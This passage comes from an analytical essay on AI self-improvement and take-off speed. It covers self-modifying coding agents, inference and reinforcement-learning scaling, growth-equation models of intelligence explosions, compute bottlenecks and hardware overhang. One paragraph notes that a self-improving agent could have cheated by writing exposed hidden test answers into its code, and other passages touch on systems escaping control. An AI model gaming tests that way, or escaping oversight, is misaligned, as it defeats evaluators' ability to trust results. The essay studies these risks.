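| No archive, only the latest version | 23% | 14% | about $10,000 |

The third row is the most useful for judging a take-off. The same unimproved agent wrote all the changes, so earlier gains could not make later changes easier, yet the score still rose by 19 points. Self-improvement accounts for the other 11 of the 30 points, at more than twice the cost. The unimproved agent's gains levelled off quickly, so it might fall further behind the full system in a longer run. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the full system would level off too, and a run already takes about two weeks.

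The archive mattered even more. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, and a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. A version that always built on the current best agent reached 39.7 per cent. This is the local-optimum problem from the delivery route, and keeping inferior versions took fairly few resources and helped the search get around it.

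The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best attempt, all sensible but familiar techniques. The final agent did about as well as OpenHands, a human-designed system that used the same language model and scored 51 per cent on the same 200 tasks. Some improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final agent scored 59.5 per cent and the starting agent 19 per cent. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini gained only about one point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvements are general, which seems to overstate the result.

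The setup also allowed the kind of cheating seen in Eurisko. The instructions for diagnosing a failed task included that task's hidden tests, so an agent could have written the answers into its code. Zhang and colleagues read the records and found no sign of this.

The system could not change its language model, which would have cost too much to retrain, or its procedure for choosing which agent to modify next. Later systems have begun to loosen the second restriction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. As long as the model is fixed, though, the search can only find better ways to use it, and these must eventually run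 out.

### The price of rare successes

On unsolved problems, AI systems now gain little for the money spent. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran AI systems on 68 open problems from its FrontierMath Erdős collection. They solved two on a fixed budget. Across all attempts, they reportedly solved five for a total of more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 each. Although that is cheap for a result that mathematicians had failed to reach, it is expensive when a search needs thousands of such steps.

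Even an answer that looks correct may be of little use. In December 2025, Google DeepMind tried Aletheia, a mathematical research agent with a built-in checker that reviews each proposed solution, on 700 open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that only 13 of the 200 answers that could be clearly assessed, or 6.5 per cent, were useful. Someone had to go through the other 187 as well. When a formal proof checker such as Lean can't do this work, the search also requires expert mathematicians' time.

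### Searching by thinking longer

A language model can also search within a single answer. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps, trying different approaches and abandoning those that seem to fail. They act as their own evaluator. Developers can get more of this search by spending more on inference compute, so that the model thinks for longer about a question, or on reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

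OpenAI published a chart for each when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. The charts plot scores on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale, and both show roughly straight lines. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to about 80 per cent. In the middle of the range, this corresponds to

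score = *a* + 30 × log₁₀(inference compute),

where *a* depends on the model. Each tenfold increase adds 30 points, whether it takes the cost of an answer from $1 to $10 or from $1,000 to $10,000. The line has to bend eventually, since no score can exceed 100 per cent.

The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in October 2025 that the line for reinforcement learning compute was only about half as steep as the line for inference compute. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute took the score from about 33 to 66 per cent. A gain that requires *k* times as much inference compute therefore requires about *k*² times as much reinforcement learning compute. Going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, fits this estimate: the score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold.

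Ord then compared both with pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Other researchers had estimated that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Squaring that figure implies that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much compute to achieve the same gain.

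Scaling up reinforcement learning has nevertheless been cheap, because it started so small. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025 and that other companies were not far behind, so the cheap gains were nearly over.

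Critics accept much of the arithmetic but dispute what follows from it. Ord finds that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one case. One critic replied that the next thousandfold increase may allow as much additional thinking as the last one did, and that customers will pay more for models that can finish longer tasks. Ord answered that inference, unlike training, must be paid for with every use, so an answer that costs 100 times as much must also be worth 100 times as much to somebody. He admitted that he had worded one conclusion more strongly than he meant to, namely that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

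Another objection is that efficiency gains can sustain progress without more spending. If better algorithms make compute three times as productive each year and hardware becomes 1.4 times as cost-effective, a constant budget buys ten times as much effective compute every 1.6 years. Even a logarithmic curve then produces steady progress. Ord's estimates also come from a handful of company charts, some without numbers on the compute axis, and cover models only up to GPT-5. And as with Elo ratings in chess, it isn't clear that equal gains in score have equal value. The last few points may let a model solve an open problem whose answer someone might pay $100,000 for.

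### An older model as a preview of the next

If more thinking can make up for less training, it may also make a take-off smoother. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its next model will be able to design a biological weapon. Without this trade-off, it has to train the model before testing it, and may then discover several dangerous abilities at once. With the trade-off, it can give its current model, whose behaviour it already knows, 100 times the usual inference compute and test it on a design task in a secure environment. If the current model fails even then, the next one will probably fail with its normal amount of inference compute.

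On this argument, each ability is slow and expensive at first and becomes cheap a generation later. Governments and companies see it while few people can afford it, and the high price limits how many copies can run. The current model could also help supervise its successor, since extra thinking time would partly make up for its lower ability.

The estimates above suggest that testing a model with 100 times its normal inference compute would not fully preview a successor trained with 100 times as much compute. If 1,000 times the inference compute matches 100 times the training compute, then 100 times the inference compute matches only about 22 times the training compute. A laboratory would have to test its current model with 1,000 times the normal inference compute, or the successor could still surprise the laboratory.

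Some problems may also stay out of reach however much thinking a model does. No amount of extra thinking would have allowed GPT-2 to solve AIME problems. Defenders of the preview argument reply that nobody had trained GPT-2 to reason at length, but a GPT-2 with enough of that training would be a different model. Similarly, a person who has failed to solve a problem in 20 years is unlikely to solve it in 40, even if a more able person needs only a month. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because doubling the time is a tiny step on a logarithmic scale, and no one lives long enough to try the hundredfold increase that the argument requires.

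A preview can reveal only those abilities that the older model nearly has, so a failed test is weak evidence about the rest. Suppose the extra compute allows 100 independent attempts, and a perfect evaluator picks out any success. A model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts then has a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 10 per cent, and if it succeeds once in a million, 0.01 per cent. Long chains of thought can do better than independent attempts, because each step builds on earlier ones, but the same limit applies to them.

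The most serious objection for take-off speed is that a search might find a better architecture, the basic design of the model. On the o1 curve, a design that used compute 100 times as efficiently would raise a score from 20 to 80 per cent with the same compute. Testing an older model with more inference compute can't reveal this gain in advance, because it measures only the old design. The known curves therefore give a rough estimate of how fast progress will be if nobody finds anything better, not an upper limit.

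None of the searches described here has produced such a jump in AI itself. The quantum search's 290-fold improvement was in a single routine, which calculates arcsines. The complete simulations needed between 2.5 and 11.8 times fewer resources. Even in a well-studied field, one component can evidently still have room for a large improvement, though the whole system usually improves by much less.

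An expensive demonstration of an ability also needn't come long before a cheap version. A language model can produce about 100 tokens, or word fragments, a second. If a person's reasoning amounts to one token a second for eight hours a day, the model works about 300 times as fast. A problem that takes a person a month would take the model about two and a half hours, or ten days if the model needed 100 times as much thinking. Laboratories could therefore follow the first demonstration with a cheap successor as quickly as they can train new models, which may take only months.

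## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

A laboratory that can train a successor model within months may find each successor quicker to build than the last, or slower. As in the search example with *g*, this depends on whether each gain helps the next one by more than the next one gets harder. Economists describe this kind of feedback with a short equation, and many recent models of take-off start from it:

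d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

*A* is the ability of an AI system on some numerical scale, and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it grows at time *t*. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The returns exponent *r*, the power to which *A* is raised, determines how strongly the growth rate depends on *A*. If *r* is 0, the rate doesn't depend on *A*, so *A* grows in a straight line. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate, which gives exponential growth. If *r* is above 1, doubling *A* more than doubles the rate, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising too.

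The table starts with *A* at 1 and sets *k* to 1 a year.

| *r* | First doubling | From 500 to 1,000 | Whole thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 18.5 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 7 months | 10 days | 1.9 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. The three cases would be hard to tell apart from the first doubling alone, even though one takes two years and another takes a lifetime.

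When *r* is 1.5, *A* in the equation rises to infinity in exactly two years, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or a singularity. As with the search whose *g* was 3, some limit would stop a real system before then, but the equation may still describe much of the rise.

As with Elo ratings, the choice of scale matters. Exponential growth has an *r* of 1 when measured by *A* and 0 when measured by the logarithm of *A*. An asymptote is less sensitive to the choice, because if *A* goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

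### Where *r* comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research produces new ideas. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives its central equation as

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each. The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent *β* accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The power on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so growth fades if the number of researchers stays fixed. Jones argued that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because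 the population, and with it the number of researchers, had too.

AI could make the number of researchers grow much faster. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and let *C* be the computing power available for running AI researchers. A company can then run *C* × *A* of them, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

If computing power stays fixed, everything in front of *A* is a constant, and this is the original growth equation with

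*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Growth therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. With a *λ* of 0.6 and a *β* of 0.25, *r* is 1.35. If *λ* stays the same but ideas get harder to find much faster, with a *β* of 0.9, *r* is 0.7. The derivation counts additional copies of the same researcher but not smarter researchers, so Forethought treats it as something of a lower bound on what AI research could achieve.

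### Estimating the returns to software research

Forethought published two papers in 2025 that estimate these returns, but their *r* is a different quantity, the number of times AI software doubles each time total research to date doubles. "Doubling ratio" is a safer name for it. In the simple model above it equals *λ*/*β*, so the values that gave an *r* of 1.35 give a doubling ratio of 2.4. Both measures have their threshold at 1 but differ everywhere else, so putting a doubling ratio into the growth equation will usually greatly overstate the acceleration.

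"Software" here means everything except computing power, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. It doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the model on the same hardware.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) uses Epoch AI's data on several kinds of software. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times (uncertainty range 0.8 to 2.4) for each doubling of research effort, which Epoch approximated by the number of researchers in the field. The central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. After allowing for kinds of progress that these figures miss, Forethought put the number of doublings at roughly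 1 to 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in these fields had more computing power every year and might have found much less without the increase.

The second paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), makes the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Doubling ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
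| Count gains in ability as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Stop the growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the chance to try new algorithms at ever larger scales | 1.7 |
| Assume that the easiest improvements are gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought put the plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that software progress would accelerate once AI did all the research.

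The result is so close to the threshold that almost any one adjustment could change the answer. The first doubles the ratio, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without it, the final figure would be 0.6 and progress would fade. In an appendix, Forethought considers only how cheaply a model runs, gets a ratio between 1 and 2, and concludes that acceleration still seems fairly likely. But this calculation leaves out the last three rows of the table, which together reduce the ratio by 70 per cent, to between 0.3 and 0.6. Forethought's case for acceleration therefore depends on AI researchers becoming more able, not just cheaper to run.

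The August model also treats computing power as half of the research input, so extra AI labour counts for less than in the simple Jones model. With its middle values, the exponent in the growth equation is

*r* = 1 + (0.6 × 0.5) − 0.25 = 1.05.

With an *r* of 1.05, software has to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubles once. The model also assumes that returns get worse as software approaches its limits, and *r* falls from 1.2 to 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits. In the middle case, then, research speeds up abruptly when AI takes it over, barely accelerates after that, and later slows down.

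### The size of the modelled explosion

The August simulation begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought assumes this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a middle value of 8. Computing power stays constant from then on. Forethought runs the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from the plausible ranges, and counts how often progress reaches a given size.

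| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Three years' worth of AI progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of recent progress, so matching three years of total progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software progress.

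A sixfold speed-up would do that in one year even if the pace never rose further. Under Forethought's assumptions, the initial speed-up is at least sixfold in about 60 per cent of cases, close to the 57 per cent in the table. The three-year result could therefore come almost entirely from the first jump in speed. Ten years' worth of progress usually requires strong feedback as well, or an unusually large first jump.

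The evidence for the first jump is thin. When five AI researchers were asked about the total speed-up in software, their answers implied a tenfold increase. When they were asked about each source separately, their answers implied a 28-fold increase. A simple formula gave a 15-fold speed-up. Forethought chose lower figures, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easy improvements.

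The room left for improvement is even less certain. Forethought supposes that the first AI to automate research will take about 10,000 times as many computing operations to train as a human brain performs while growing up. It then guesses how far learning could improve beyond the human level, for example with better teaching material or more training data than anyone could read in a lifetime. Combining the two, it estimates that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient. Epoch has found a hundredfold gain over three years for models at the level of GPT-2, but no examples of much bigger gains over any period. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

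Self-improvement that fades can also be fast at first. In the March paper's example, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the doubling ratio is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. By Forethought's rough comparison, that is about as fast as leading AI systems improve now with the help of new hardware. With a ratio of 3 instead, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

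### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have tried it, and experiments need computing power. If the hardware is fixed, a million additional AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for it. Epoch AI has made this objection precise with a formula that economists use for factories:

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

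For AI research, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power, *L* is the amount of thinking, and *α* is the weight of computing power, here 0.5. The parameter *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *ρ* is 0, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computing power, but when it is below 0, a fixed amount of computing power limits the pace of progress however much thinking is added. The table shows how many times faster than today research would go if computing power stayed fixed.

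| *ρ* | 1,000 times the thinking | 1,000,000 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Epoch pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. It argued that, at this value, a software-only explosion would fade before software became ten times as efficient.

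Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, replies that estimates from factories are a poor guide to a software explosion. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

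Better software also lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same machines. A sceptic can answer that this holds only for small experiments, and that the ones that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Forethought responds that training runs grew faster than the supply of computing power over a decade, so the world could run far fewer of those large experiments by the end of it, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is a good reply to the claim that only the largest experiments matter. It is weaker against the general objection, because total computing power grew enormously over that decade, and the explosion in question would have to happen without such growth.

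Finally, Forethought argues that researchers need only one way around the bottleneck. They might learn enough from small experiments, or improve the software around a model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did within the limits of a fixed model.

Forethought considers a *ρ* between −0.2 and 0 most likely. It argues that values in this range make little difference in the early stages, though the table shows a threefold difference once thinking has grown a thousandfold. It sees a 10 to 40 per cent chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. Neither side has measured *ρ* directly for AI research. The manufacturing figure was measured in a different field, and Forethought bases its range largely on its judgement that a ceiling below 10 or even 30 times today's pace would be implausibly low.

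### How long one cycle takes

In the growth equation, AI improves continuously. In practice, a laboratory has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the next cycle can benefit. The time this takes is called the generation time, and Forethought's 2026 paper shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

Even without cycles, growth can be faster than exponential and never reach an asymptote. An example is

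d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*.

When *A* grows at a rate of *A* log *A*, its percentage growth rate is log *A*, which rises for ever, yet *A* is finite on every date. A curve has an asymptote if the times it needs for each small step towards infinity add up to a finite total. The total is finite for a growth rate of *A*^1.5 but infinite for *A* log *A*. A percentage growth rate that rises for ever without producing an asymptote is rare in a smooth model, because any *r* above 1, even 1.001, produces one, but it is normal when improvement comes in cycles.

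Take the example with an *r* of 1.5 again, but let *A* change only once every three months.

| Time | *A* with continuous improvement | *A* with three-month cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 years | 16 | 6.1 |
| 1.75 years | 64 | 10 |
| 2 years | infinite | 18 |
| 2.5 years | – | 92 |
| 3 years | – | 1,693 |

After two years there have been eight cycles, and each has added a finite amount. A larger *r* would make the numbers grow faster but could never make them infinite. An asymptote requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the generation time has to fall towards zero fast enough. If the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into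 two years, and adding even the same small amount to *A* in every cycle is enough to reach infinity.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory can't produce a new chip any faster. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on they become 16 times as fast every year, which is extremely quick but still ordinary exponential growth.

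Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion could well follow a similar course. Progress would accelerate while AI takes over the research and the cycles get shorter, continue at a high but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and level off near some limit on ability. The paper doesn't estimate the shortest possible cycle for AI, but it suggests that governments could require laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

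The 2025 papers gave this less weight. The March paper noted that a laboratory could use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, for instance, it could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. The August paper tested a version in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and its results hardly changed. But that version sets no minimum length for a training run, so it doesn't address the later objection.

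### Is a slow take-off a narrow target?

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign its own thinking should "either flatline or blow up", because its improvements feed back into the system that makes them. He compared it to an investor who uses the returns on a bond to buy more bonds. He thought only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would lead to a gradual takeoff, through what he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

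In the growth equation, *r* = 1 separates growth that fades from growth that reaches infinity. But a take-off covers only a finite distance, and the time it needs changes smoothly as *r* passes 1. With *k* at 1 a year, a thousandfold gain takes 8.3 years if *r* is 0.95, 6.9 years if it is 1 and 5.8 years if it is 1.05. In the last case growth would reach infinity only after 20 years, and some limit will probably have intervened by then.

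"Flatline" is also too strong a word for what happens when *r* is below 1. With an *r* from 0.5 to 1, the system still becomes a thousand times as able in 7 to 61 years. If the pace constant *k* is 0.1 instead of 1, that gain takes 19 years even with an *r* of 1.5, although the last doubling takes only about three months. A minimum generation time widens the keyhole further, because it turns growth that would have reached infinity into steady exponential growth. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a wiki page about Yudkowsky's claim, mentions another model in which take-off is continuous for a large range of values of an additional parameter.

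People may also try to keep growth close to exponential, even if nothing in the technology keeps it there. Governments could restrict AI research whenever progress seemed too fast and loosen the restrictions whenever it seemed too slow. Forethought's March paper compares this with the response to COVID-19, when governments tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell.

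Yudkowsky argued in his post that nobody can predict the course of a hard take-off quantitatively, because jumps and bottlenecks will disturb any formula. A commenter replied that this is a reason to say "I don't know", not to call a slow take-off unlikely. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone confident of a slow take-off.

The claim holds up well in one respect, which is that a process that has looked unremarkable for years can finish within days if *r* stays well above 1 and cycles keep getting shorter. In the first table, for example, the first doubling takes seven months and the last takes ten days. Early data can't rule out such a finish, because *r* and the generation time may both change later.

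### Friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now improves AI but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. He argues that a true explosion needs a closed loop in which each round yields more than the last and nothing is lost. He expects losses at every stage, and thinks that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

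Lambert's first reason is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. An agent like Karpathy's does well when it has one score to improve, but a better score doesn't always mean a more useful model. The best researchers combine many ideas without letting them undermine one another. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also recalls the excitement about "AutoML", software meant to design AI models automatically, which never changed his job as a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022.

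Lambert's second reason is that each additional agent helps less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. The agents are also very similar, so they tend to propose the same solutions. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law from computer science, which describes how the part of a task that can't be shared out limits the gain from adding workers. If 90 per cent of a project can be split among agents working in parallel, ten agents make it about five times as fast, 100 make it about nine times as fast, and even 10,000 make it less than ten times as fast.

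The third reason is money. Cheap experiments can run with little supervision, but people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle than the others. It matters most to the fear that a system will escape control, because such a system would need that computing power.

The equations already include some of this friction, since duplicated effort lowers *λ* and a step that agents can't speed up acts like a *ρ* below 0. Lambert estimates neither effect, and his examples come from laboratories where people still assign the work. He thinks AI managers will soon face the same difficulty, but a system that understands the whole project might divide it up much better than a person can. Even if he is right, a ceiling of ten times today's pace would still be fast, since a constant tenfold speed-up would, as Forethought notes, fit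 a decade of progress into every year. His argument is therefore better evidence against a runaway explosion than against rapid change. He also doubts that automated research will find the new paradigms it needs, but a system that did find one would escape much of the friction he describes.

### What each take-off needs

The last example combines *r* with the generation time. Suppose that going from human level to far beyond it takes a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings. Assume also that the first doubling takes one month when cycles can be as short as necessary. In the right-hand column, every cycle takes at least three months and at most doubles the system's ability.

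| *r* | Cycles of any length | Cycles of at least three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 3.3 months | 2.5 years |

An *r* of 0.5 gives a slow take-off in both columns, even though the first few doublings are quick. With an *r* of 1 or more, short cycles produce a hard take-off within months, while three-month cycles stretch it to two and a half years, whether *r* is 1 or 1.5.

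A long generation time is reassuring only if each generation does little more than double the system's ability. If each three-month generation multiplied ability by ten, three generations would complete the take-off in nine months.

Cycle lengths vary greatly between kinds of improvement. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades to design. A better method for the main stage of training takes months, and an agent can rewrite the tools around it in seconds. The fastest cycles probably stop producing gains soon if the underlying model stays the same. A hard take-off is thus most likely if *r* is at least about 1 and a system can make large improvements to itself without long training runs. A slow one is more likely if *r* is well below 1, or if each modest gain needs a full training run, a long experiment or a new generation of chips.

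## Why a late arrival makes a hard take-off more likely

However short its cycles are, a system needs machines to run on, and how many are available depends partly on when it arrives. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, approached this question through a forecast by several well-known AI researchers. The researchers expected computers more powerful than a human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and the software for human-level AI to follow within about twenty years, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

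The second step is the doubtful one, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. In a blog post about the argument, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) pointed out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought larger improvements. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done one after another. If so, 10,000 researchers working for one year probably couldn't achieve as much as 1,000 researchers working for ten.

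### Waiting for hardware or waiting for insight

If hardware is the limit, researchers know roughly what to build and are waiting for a machine big enough to run it. The first human-level AI then uses nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. They can't run a second copy until they get more hardware, so at first the AI's total work grows only as fast as hardware does.

If insight is the limit, computers become powerful enough for human-level AI and keep improving for years before anyone knows how to build it. Whoever finds the insight can then immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg concluded that people who think the software is easy should expect an early, softer take-off, while those who think it is hard should expect a late and very sharp one. He found it difficult to argue coherently for a late, smooth take-off.

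Suppose that the computing power a project can afford doubles every two years, and that in 2030 it is just enough to run one copy of a human-level AI. The third column of the table shows how many copies the project could run on the day the software arrives. The last column repeats the calculation for an AI that needs 1,000 times as much inference compute per copy.

| Software arrives | Delay | Copies on the first day | Copies if each needs 1,000 times as much |
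|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2040 | 10 years | 32 | 0 |
| 2050 | 20 years | 1,024 | 1 |
| 2060 | 30 years | 32,768 | 32 |

A delay of *d* years gives 2^(*d*/*T*)/*m* copies, where *T* is the hardware doubling time in years and *m* is the factor by which the computing power each copy needs has grown. If *T* is two years, an AI that needs 1,000 times as much computing power cancels out about twenty years of hardware growth.

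A project that had the software in 2030 would also be running 1,024 copies by 2050, even if the AI did nothing to speed up hardware. But people would have spent those twenty years living with 2 copies, then 4, then 8, and so on. If the software first arrives in 2050, all 1,024 copies appear at once.

If insights come no faster when ten times as many people look for them, as the argument assumes, a thousand copies of a human-level AI may not find the next insight much faster either. Spare hardware helps more if it lets each copy think faster, though slow experiments would still limit progress. A long delay is also some evidence that improvements are hard to find, and they may stay hard to find after AI reaches human level, which would mean a low returns exponent *r*. A hardware overhang therefore removes only one of the obstacles to a hard take-off.

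### Would a weaker AI use the hardware first?

The main objection is that an AI able to exploit the spare hardware would have a slightly worse predecessor, with a poorer algorithm or poorer training data, that could exploit the same hardware a little earlier. By the time human-level AI arrived, the hardware would already be running systems nearly as good. This objection applies Christiano's general point about weaker versions to hardware.

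Defenders of the overhang argument reply that a single insight may separate the AI from all earlier systems. Without that insight, a predecessor couldn't make good use of the extra machines. If a predecessor did have it, that system would make the jump itself, so the objection only implies that the jump would come earlier.

Which side is right depends on how much of the progress comes from a single insight. Suppose the software must become 1,000 times as efficient before it can do a researcher's job on affordable hardware. If the gain comes from ten insights that each double efficiency, and one arrives every two years, companies will find uses for each intermediate version, but if it comes from one insight, there will be no intermediate versions. The software could therefore arrive late simply because it took many small steps, so a late but smooth take-off is easier to defend than Sandberg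 thought.

Recent history is a partial test of this argument. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the resources already available for AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to designs better suited to AI. Vast amounts of digital text were available for training. According to the essay, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, which works out to a doubling about every five months.

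That was a large overhang, but companies needed more than four years to use it, and a series of weaker systems used the hardware at each stage. So the objection has held up well so far for language models. But most of the spare capacity was in factories that still had to make the chips. An AI that ran well on chips people already owned would not face that delay.

### The machines that trained the model

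In Sandberg's hardware-limited case, the first AI needs the largest machine just to run. Today's models need the largest machines for training, but a finished copy runs on a small part of one. So even an AI that arrives as soon as the hardware allows has spare computing capacity.

A rough calculation gives the size of this reserve. A typical language model needs about three times as much computation to process a token during training as during use. Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same machines could process about 60 trillion tokens, or 6.9 million a second. That is enough for 69,000 copies that each produce 100 tokens a second, or for nearly 7 million that each produce one. The model's size doesn't affect this result, because a larger model needs proportionally more computation both for training and for each copy. The real numbers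 would be lower, since chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training a model.

Published estimates are at least as high. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate of "millions" of copies from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky, who expected that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. These figures depend heavily on the assumed size of the training run and on how fast a copy has to think.

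The number of copies also depends on how the AI reaches human level. If it gets there by thinking longer about each question, as reasoning models do, each copy needs more hardware. With 100 times as much inference compute per task, the company above could run 690 copies instead of 69,000, and with 1,000 times as much, only 69. Forethought adds that the first human-level systems might then cost more than human workers, which would give people time to study them before they spread.

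This relief may not last long, because developers can train a new model to produce the expensive model's answers directly. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go. Two copies of a model played 25,000 games against each other, using thousands of runs of the model to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of this search, so that its first guess became nearly as good as the search had been, and repeated the process.

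In the comments on the LessWrong essay, the writer Gwern argued that models like o1 are useful mainly for producing training data in this way. A company might never release the expensive version and instead wait until a cheap one exists. Outsiders would then miss the period when human-level AI was expensive and rare. Other commenters doubted that the method would work well outside mathematics and programming, because it is harder to tell which answers are right in other fields.

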